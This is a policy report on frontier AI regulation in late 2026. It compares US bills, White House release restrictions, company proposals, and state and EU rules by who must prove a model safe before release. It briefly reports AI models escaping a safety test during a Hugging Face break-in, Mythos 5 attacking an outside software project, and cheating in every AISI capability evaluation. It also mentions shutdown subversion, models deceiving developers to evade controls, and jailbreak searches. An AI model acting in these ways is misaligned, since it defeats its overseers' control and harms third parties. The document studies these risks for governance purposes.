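OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was ready while Anthropic's models were still offline. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted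 to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

OpenAI complied, and on June 26 it opened a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In a memo to staff, Sam Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). The company presented its cooperation as voluntary, but in its announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, it objected to making such a process the long-term default because the process keeps the best tools from users and people who defend computer networks. OpenAI said it was cooperating because this seemed the best route to a wide release within weeks.

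In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI also reports using more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of requests. It acknowledges that such tests cannot cover every way someone might use the model or combine it with other tools.

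The government had seen the model's capabilities before the preview, and on July 8 it gave OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch, Axios reported. The public does not know what officials learned in those twelve days, which of OpenAI's results they relied on, or what would have made them refuse.

### Voluntary on paper, licensing in practice?

Officials have consistently denied that they license AI models. In July, a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The same report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites people familiar with the matter who described the opposite. One said future limited releases would need explicit government approval of the partners involved. Another said a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle,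 whose stated purpose is to find and fix software flaws, would let the White House decide which companies could have new models.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case against the denials. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one, because the administration now determines the standards, the early users and the release date. He argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so OpenAI's consent two weeks later was voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) repeated the charge of "de facto" licensing in October in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare.

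The denials are accurate about the order, which compels nobody, but they do not fit what happened to Fable 5. The government stopped that product by legal command, and the cabinet member responsible later said his department had approved its return. The evidence of compulsion is weaker for GPT-5.6. No order forced OpenAI to wait, and it may have judged a short delay worthwhile for its own reasons. But OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best product overnight, which put it in a poor position to refuse a request.

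In June the government exercised what this report calls a power to block, and for a few weeks the developers carried a burden of proof much like the one under an approval rule. Approval rules normally come with a published standard, a procedure and a right to appeal, so a company knows what it has to show. Here the developers had to satisfy officials, but no public text set out what would satisfy them. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS). The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, called the ban on foreign users of Fable "chaotic" and thought it might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

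Neither Conner nor Anthropic objects to the government having the power to stop a dangerous release. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. On the day it lost its models, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A bill senators discussed later in the year would have created such a power.

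The voluntary framework might have settled some of these points. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described it as still unclear how the review would work, which models counted as frontier models and whether taking part was really voluntary. On August 3 an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had still not published it five weeks later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

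A coalition from the left and the right has asked for the review framework to be published. Most people who have read it work for large companies, and developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In mid-October Conner was still asking which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether companies that followed it could also share their models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AISI, which had helped test Fable 5 before its launch.

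## What would the proposals before the US Congress require?

As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the proposals to regulate frontier models. Several bills and drafts were circulating, along with plans from the companies they would regulate. Most of these proposals would allow the public release of a model whose safety is in doubt. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

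### Compulsory tests and audits

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a U.S. Senate bill from September 2025, is the oldest of the main bills. It would require developers to take part in testing at the Department of Energy. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Until then, the law would not cover a developer that built an equally capable model with less computation.

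A company would become a covered developer, with a duty to take part, once it took steps to start a training run. From then on, it would face the bill's daily fines if it refused to hand over materials, even if it never released the model. But a company that cooperated could use the model internally as it liked, because the bill's ban on deployment applies only to giving outsiders access.

The department would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include any loss of control. The bill defines loss of control broadly enough to cover a model that merely behaves contrary to its instructions. Every current frontier model would probably meet that definition, since AISI found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. This matters little while the bill has no pass mark, but Congress would have to narrow the definition before adding one, or no model could pass.

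Much of the testing would be classified, and the department would send its formal report to the developer. It would also prepare options for Congress in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. As of mid-2026, LegisLetter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 2938*, listed no action since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced.

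In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have favored disclosure and private audits. They circulated a draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. On July 23, Obernolte introduced a new bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan and Republican Scott Franklin among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The first section of this report gave the bill's definition of catastrophic risk.

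The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. "Large" developers would also have to register, publish a safety framework and have a yearly independent audit. The thresholds for this tier are $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The thresholds for "very large" developers are $5 billion and $10 billion, which the post estimates would cover about five companies.

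Each of those five or so companies would have to hire a licensed private verifier for ongoing assessment. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the verifier would judge whether the company's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This is close to asking whether the company is safe enough. But the LessWrong post calls the act "a visibility bill at heart", and assessing a whole company is different from permitting the release of one model. The company with the doubtful model in the first section could probably release it under this bill if it reported the risk honestly.

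The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply before release in one respect, because large developers would have to report catastrophic risk even when it came from internal use. The act defines catastrophic risk to include risk from developing, storing or using a model. Fines for breaking the reporting rules could reach $1 million per violation per day.

On the same day, House members unveiled a bill that would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill followed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models escaped a safety test. Unlike a rule on release, a shutdown power could apply to such an incident because it covers models that are already running.

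### The unpublished Senate draft

In September 2026, senators discussed giving the government power to block certain AI releases. The proposal came from talks among three influential senators: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair; and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the negotiations. Their draft would also impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws.

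Stan reports that the duty of care would require companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. This resembles the "reasonable care" requirement in the final version of California's SB 1047. According to Reuters, the commerce secretary might request proof, but it would concern these precautions rather than the model's safety.

The government would be able to block the model itself, but nobody outside the talks knows what it would have to show first. That standard would determine whether a model of uncertain safety could be released.

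It was also unclear which dangers the bill would cover. Cruz wrote on X that he was working with Thune and Klobuchar on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A bill limited to those threats would not cover the hacking abilities that prompted the White House's order in June, or models that act against their developers' instructions.

Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. But the three senators' talks stalled before they published a text.

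### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. Sanders and Casar announced it on September 3 without releasing its full text, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get. They introduced it later that month.

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two ways in their summary. The first is AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

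Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines superintelligence more narrowly than the Sanders–Casar bill. A system would have to match or exceed human performance across most domains, work autonomously for long stretches, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the first criterion alone might be enough. Current models already outperform most people at many tasks, so a strict reading of that bill could make existing products illegal. Reason magazine made this complaint in November, noting that the bill also outlaws systems with certain "precursor" traits.

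The bill would create a cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

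Under a ban of this kind, prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a system met the definition of superintelligence to convict someone of building it. Experts could disagree about that as easily as they disagree about safety, and the doubt would favor the developer. The temporary pause, by contrast, would stop advanced development whatever the evidence about any one model. The sponsors' summary does not specify how strong a developer's case would have to be in the new agency's reviews, so the pause could be followed by either an approval rule or a weaker testing rule.

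According to Reason, Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), a priority for the next Congress. The ban would apply to work inside companies, much of which never leads directly to a release.

### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy document with no named author, borrows from the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. The US Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities by hazard, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories, so that more dangerous materials require stronger protection. The framework would have government agencies write a similar scale for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

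Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to the companies' facilities and models. They would check safeguards while a model was still in development. The framework compares them with the Pentagon staff who work in weapons manufacturers' plants. Their access would meet a need that arose in July, when AISI could not confirm why Mythos 5 had attacked a stranger's software project because it could not see how Anthropic had trained the model.

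The framework does not specify what happens if an examiner and a company disagree. Examiners would "identify and address" risks, but the framework states no power for them to stop a release. The specific penalties, for companies that knowingly hide serious risks or recklessly disregard warning signs, appear in a part about military and intelligence AI. The framework also has no rule for a model whose hazard level is uncertain. The agencies could assign such a model to the higher level by default, in which case the developer would have to show that it belonged lower, or to the lower level, in which case the examiners would have to show that it belonged higher.

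### What the companies propose

Anthropic gave lawmakers its own confidential draft bill, which Politico described in October, citing three people familiar with it. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) summarizes the terms. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their advanced models. If an evaluator found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, it would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Commerce officials could then ask a federal judge to keep that model off the market or stop people from using it.

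Under Anthropic's draft, the judge could act only against a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act uses the same two figures to define which risks a company must assess and report, rather than to limit when the government may intervene.

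The word "imminent" probably matters more than the number 50. The doubtful model might contribute to far more than 50 deaths, but the chance is at most 1 in 1,000 and nobody knows when an attack might happen. A judge would have trouble calling that imminent, so the company could release the model. The evaluator's reporting deadline would also be counted from the end of the assessment, even if the evaluator noticed the problem much earlier.

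Some of the draft looks like a response to June, when the Commerce Department, without going to court, made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* says the department would effectively be the only agency able to stop a model under the draft, and it would need a judge's order. A jailbreak that exposed a few software flaws would be unlikely to count as dangerous enough. The government might still have other legal powers, though, and Tech Times UK cautions against assuming that the draft would remove them all.

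In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

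This goes further than the company's draft as Politico described it, because the government could act before a dangerous model existed. Unusually, the waiting period would not depend on anyone proving anything. Evaluators would have two or three months to look for problems before the model began to speed up the company's research, when a hidden flaw might affect later models. But the developer would not have to meet a safety standard by the end of the wait, so the model's safety could still be in doubt after 90 days. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves.

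By June, OpenAI had its own federal plan, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which argued for concentrating on the most serious risks without creating unnecessary barriers for start-ups and researchers. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment and promised proposals for pacing development.

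On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time, The Next Web reported. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Among the companies' proposals, this one puts the burden of proof most clearly on the developer, since a lab that could not make its case would have to stop at the limit. However, an agreement among labs would not by itself have the force of law.

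The limits need a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. If a model gives the N successive words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing each word from eight equally likely options.

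Perplexity is attractive because developers can calculate it before anyone uses a model, and without a list of dangerous tasks. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It would also push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. This training can make a model much better at carrying out a cyberattack, for example, without making it better at predicting text.

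Kaplan's objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only measure. If a lab's model could become more dangerous while staying within a limit, that limit would provide false assurance, however good the safeguards the lab had to show at the next one. The objections don't apply to limits in general, and a regulator could combine perplexity with tests of specific abilities.

### Which side has to prove its case?

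The table compares the main proposals. Some entries are uncertain because no text is public.

| Proposal | Which models | Who produces the evidence | Who decides | If the evidence is inconclusive | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Energy Department testers, using the developer's materials | The developer, after taking part | The developer may release | Duty to take part starts with training; internal use unrestricted |
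| FRONTIER Act | Trained with more than 10^26 operations; more duties for bigger developers | The developer, auditors and, for the biggest, a licensed verifier | The verifier judges safeguards; the developer probably decides on release | The developer can probably release | Developers report catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft (unpublished) | Those with the most advanced abilities | The developer for its precautions; testers in dispute | The government, then a federal court | Depends on an unknown standard of proof | Unknown |
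| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence; advanced AI during the pause | Prosecutors for the ban; reviews after the pause | Courts for criminal charges; a new agency for reviews | The pause continues until the agency is ready; later reviews depend on its rules | Development covered |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | The most advanced, sorted by hazard | Federal examiners inside the company | Agencies set the required safeguards | No stated rule | Examiners present during development |
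| Anthropic's draft (confidential) | Advanced models | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The developer may release | Use covered; no reported power over training |
| Amodei's plan | Frontier labs' models | The developer, outside testers and evaluators inside the lab | The government can block risky training | The 60–90 day wait applies anyway | Both covered |
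| Altman–Brockman limits | Models that would pass an agreed level of ability | The developer | Labs agree on the limits | The developer stays below the limit | Probably both covered |

Anthropic's draft most clearly puts the burden of proof on the government, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that harm was imminent. The Senate draft would probably do the same unless it lets officials act on suspicion. Amodei's plan would give the government a power over training, but how much officials would have to prove would depend on how Congress wrote the law.

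Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and the FRONTIER Act make companies produce or hand over extensive evidence, but in practice no one has to prove that a model is safe or unsafe before its release. If the tests are inconclusive, the company loses only the time and money it spent on them.

Of the federal proposals, only Sanders's data center bill clearly calls for the government to approve products before release. The bill would make this approval rule a condition for lifting its moratorium, but Congress would have to pass another law to create the approval system. The separate Sanders–Casar pause is strict, but developers could not get out of it early by making a good safety case. The Altman–Brockman limits are a proposal to competitors.

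### Who should run the tests?

Senate negotiators were divided over who would run the safety tests, according to Stan. Klobuchar, a Democrat, said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, took a similar position in October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles for legislation and executive action. They include mandatory standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers, according to Stiffler's *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a federal role in testing as central to her plan.

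Government testers do not depend on a developer for their income and can use classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers, but they answer to politicians. The Commerce Department's testing body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the White House favored a company, or was quarreling with one, this arrangement could make findings about that company's model hard to trust.

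Private evaluators are more independent of the White House than government evaluators but less independent of the companies. Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. This would prevent bonuses for good reports, but an evaluator could still worry about losing the next contract. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness because each very large developer would hire its own verifier. However, the government would license and oversee the verifiers and could act against a lax one.

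Under a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the federal government would set binding standards, and its own examiners would check that developers met them. Accredited private verifiers would help only once their market was strong enough to resist capture by the companies. This addresses the conflict of interest at first, but it makes the shortage of government testers more serious. CAISSI's predecessor had only about 30 staff in the spring.

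Testers will need access to the developer as well as to the finished model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organization GovAI, recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. They would examine how the company monitors its AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models behave as intended. GovAI wants this work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent problems. The heads of frontier companies have already committed to hosting such assessments, so developers could begin without waiting for Congress. There is still good reason to require the assessments by law, because a company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave.

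Microsoft came out in favor of compulsory government testing in December. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that models at "the true frontier" should undergo this testing before release, in addition to the company's own tests and independent assessments. Microsoft wants industry to help design the system but governments to keep authority over the requirements. It separately asks whether the law should prohibit the most dangerous AI capabilities.

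### The override of state laws

Several of the proposals would replace some state rules with federal ones, which lawyers call preemption. Developers want a single set of requirements instead of a different one in each state. But preemption can lower the standard in a state that already demands more than the new federal law.

The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the override and the safety of frontier models as the draft's two main subjects. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also promise uniform national standards to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules.

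Anthropic's draft would override some state requirements on public disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. These are the main subjects of state laws on frontier models, so even a partial override could have a large effect. The Senate draft would also override state laws, but without a text nobody can tell which ones. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has no clause overriding them.

In September, ARI (2026) published a letter from a coalition asking Senate leaders not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government, not the companies.

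The timing of a federal override of state laws may matter as much as its scope. *Democratic governance of frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, points out that Congress could displace state laws quickly, while the federal replacement would take years to build. The blueprint relies on severe-risk evaluations, comparable company reports and third-party audits, but the methods for these and a system for certifying assessors do not exist yet. If the override came first, developers would face neither the state rules nor working federal ones in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement was ready.

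## What do laws already in force require before release?

Only China makes developers wait for official approval before release, and its officials mainly check for forbidden content. Congress has passed no law regulating frontier models, but other governments already regulate them. China has regulated public generative AI services since August 2023. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and officials have been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted laws that apply from January 1, 2027.

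Suppose the company whose model might help an attacker cause mass deaths plans to launch it on February 1, 2027, in California, New York, the EU and mainland China. The company used more than 10^26 operations to train the model and has yearly revenue of $10 billion. A real company is unlikely to launch in all four places, but the example makes the rules easy to compare.

| | California | New York | European Union | China |
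|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document due | Report summarizing catastrophic risk assessments | The same, plus a statement identifying the company and its owners | Model report justifying the remaining risk, if the company has signed the code of practice | Security assessment and registration file |
| When | By the moment of release | Report by the moment of release, statement earlier | By the moment of release, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report | Before the public launch |
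| Who reads it | The public | The public; a state office receives the statement | The EU's AI Office | Provincial and national internet regulators |
| Can anyone refuse? | No | No | Nobody has to approve, but officials can demand restriction or withdrawal | Yes |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover, here $300 million | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |

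In the two American states, the company can launch on schedule with its doubts unresolved, provided it reports them honestly and keeps to its own safety framework. It can probably launch in the EU too, but it would have to explain itself at much greater length. In China it would have to wait, though probably not because of the doubt about mass deaths.

### California's first year

*California SB 53* (2025) lets a company include the required report in a system card and publish it as late as the day of launch. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6.2 Astra that day, so outsiders had no chance to question it beforehand.

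Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the company in the example earns enough to cover the maximum fine in less than an hour. A false statement about risk does not violate the law if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Anthropic rated one risk "very low" in February and later raised the rating, so it would probably have had a defense for the earlier one.

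Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That is a little harsh, because companies must also publish the results of their assessments, though nobody has to confirm them.

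*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study whose lead writer is Scott Singer, takes a more favorable view. It starts from the dilemma that lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this by producing evidence for later rules. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims.

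A year on, checking looks like the weaker part of California's law. Ziosi and colleagues write that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Much of their study advises on choices that will shape how the law works, such as which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. There is also little official record to judge yet, and the state's first anonymized summary of incidents is not due until January 1, 2027.

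That summary may leave out the incidents people most want to know about. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception counts only if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Neither the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 nor Mythos 5's attack on a software project that month is known to have hurt anyone, so the developers probably did not have to report them to California under this rule.

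### The ban that New York removed

New York came closer to setting a real condition for release. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), as the legislature passed it, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable ...". California's vetoed SB 1047 contained a similar ban. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model acting on its own in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. "Deploying" included the company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

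New York's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction and for fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. This amounted to a power to block a release, though the state would have had to prove its case. Developers would also have had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed this bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that replaced nearly all of the bill's text with language modeled on California's law.

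Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that the amendments to New York's law removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. They also removed the provision for injunctions and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level. Cooley adds that the amendments removed a yearly audit, but the bill that Hochul signed in December did not contain one. Hochul's concern about specificity was reasonable, since the bill never defined how much risk was unreasonable. Instead of removing the standard, legislators could have defined the term, for example with a numerical limit.

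They also removed a broader definition of the incidents a company must report. The original covered a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls, if either was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That definition might well have covered the July incidents and the eleven months in which Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' traffic. New York now uses California's narrower definition, but gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with California's 15 days.

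The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* says a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This new provision resembles licensing, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act gives officials no safety grounds for rejecting it. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write further reporting rules without going back to the legislature, which may be a more important change. Cooley notes that California's law gives its agency no similar power.

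### Audits in Illinois and Massachusetts

Illinois added a requirement for outside audits in a law Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. No other state requires independent audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin a year later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may not have a financial stake in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result, and must get access to unredacted documents.

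The auditor checks whether the company has published what it should and followed its own framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), an article on the law from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is subtitled "Illinois Makes AI Companies Prove Safety Steps". Proving steps is a weaker requirement than proving that a model is safe, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every audit and still sell a dangerous model. The company can also redact the report before the state sees it, and DLA Piper finds no explicit right for officials to read the full version.

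A provision in the Massachusetts Senate's economic development bill would require independent evaluators to examine the models themselves for catastrophic risk at least every 120 days, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). The evaluators would apply their own judgment instead of the developer's framework. Their findings would be public, but the state couldn't use them to halt development.

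Anthropic calls the Massachusetts proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country, while OpenAI prefers the Illinois approach and warns that frequent reviews would slow the release of models that help defenders against cyberattacks. OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts review to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The comparison is fair about the effort involved, but a routine inspection would not be enough for a model that might cause severe harm.

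The provision may not become law. The House version of the bill contains no rules on frontier AI, and negotiators for the two chambers have been working on a compromise since July 30. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that they were still negotiating in early December and that the bill will fail if they don't finish by January 5.

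Even if its bill passes, Massachusetts will have no power to block a release. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for such laws, told the Boston broadcaster GBH that an official somewhere should be able to act on the experts' findings and stop unsafe behavior. He acknowledged that none of the state bills gave any official that power.

### The European model report

The EU, unlike the American states, asks developers for a written argument that the risk remaining after all precautions is acceptable. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and sets no minimum revenue for developers. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

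The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do this. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail in a chapter on safety and security, which independent experts wrote. Yoshua Bengio, who later backed the call for a ban on superintelligence, chaired one of the working groups. The code is optional, and companies may show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Most of the leading American developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

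A company that follows the code first writes a framework that defines levels of risk and states which ones the company will accept. It must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It then tests the model, estimates the risks and compares them with its own criteria. The comparison must include a safety margin, because tests may miss something and safeguards may work less well than expected. The company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

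The model report sets all this out for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Besides describing the model, the tests and the safeguards, it must cover three points about the decision to proceed:

- why the remaining risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold;
- how the company reached its decision, and whether outsiders had a part in it.

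This is close to a safety case. The second point is especially useful because it makes a developer name the assumptions its argument depends on. A company that relied on filters to stop misuse, for instance, would have to acknowledge that its argument fails if some traffic bypasses them. If the company later learned of a way around the filters, both it and the AI Office would know that the report needed revising.

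The doubtful model should have trouble here. If the company had promised to accept no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to an attack, an estimate as high as 1 in 1,000 would leave no margin, and the company would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. But the company chooses the criterion and could word it so that this model just met it. The code requires a justification but doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk.

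The company also does not need the AI Office to accept its justification before release, so the public may start using the model while the office is still reading it. The company must submit the report by the time the model goes on the market. If officials think the company is acting in good faith, it can submit the full report up to 15 working days later, as long as it immediately provides an interim version with the justification.

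Officials who disagree with a report can act on it, but they have to take the initiative. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool, and says this did not change when its enforcement powers began in August 2026. If talks fail, the AI Office can request information, get access to the model for its own evaluation, require the developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

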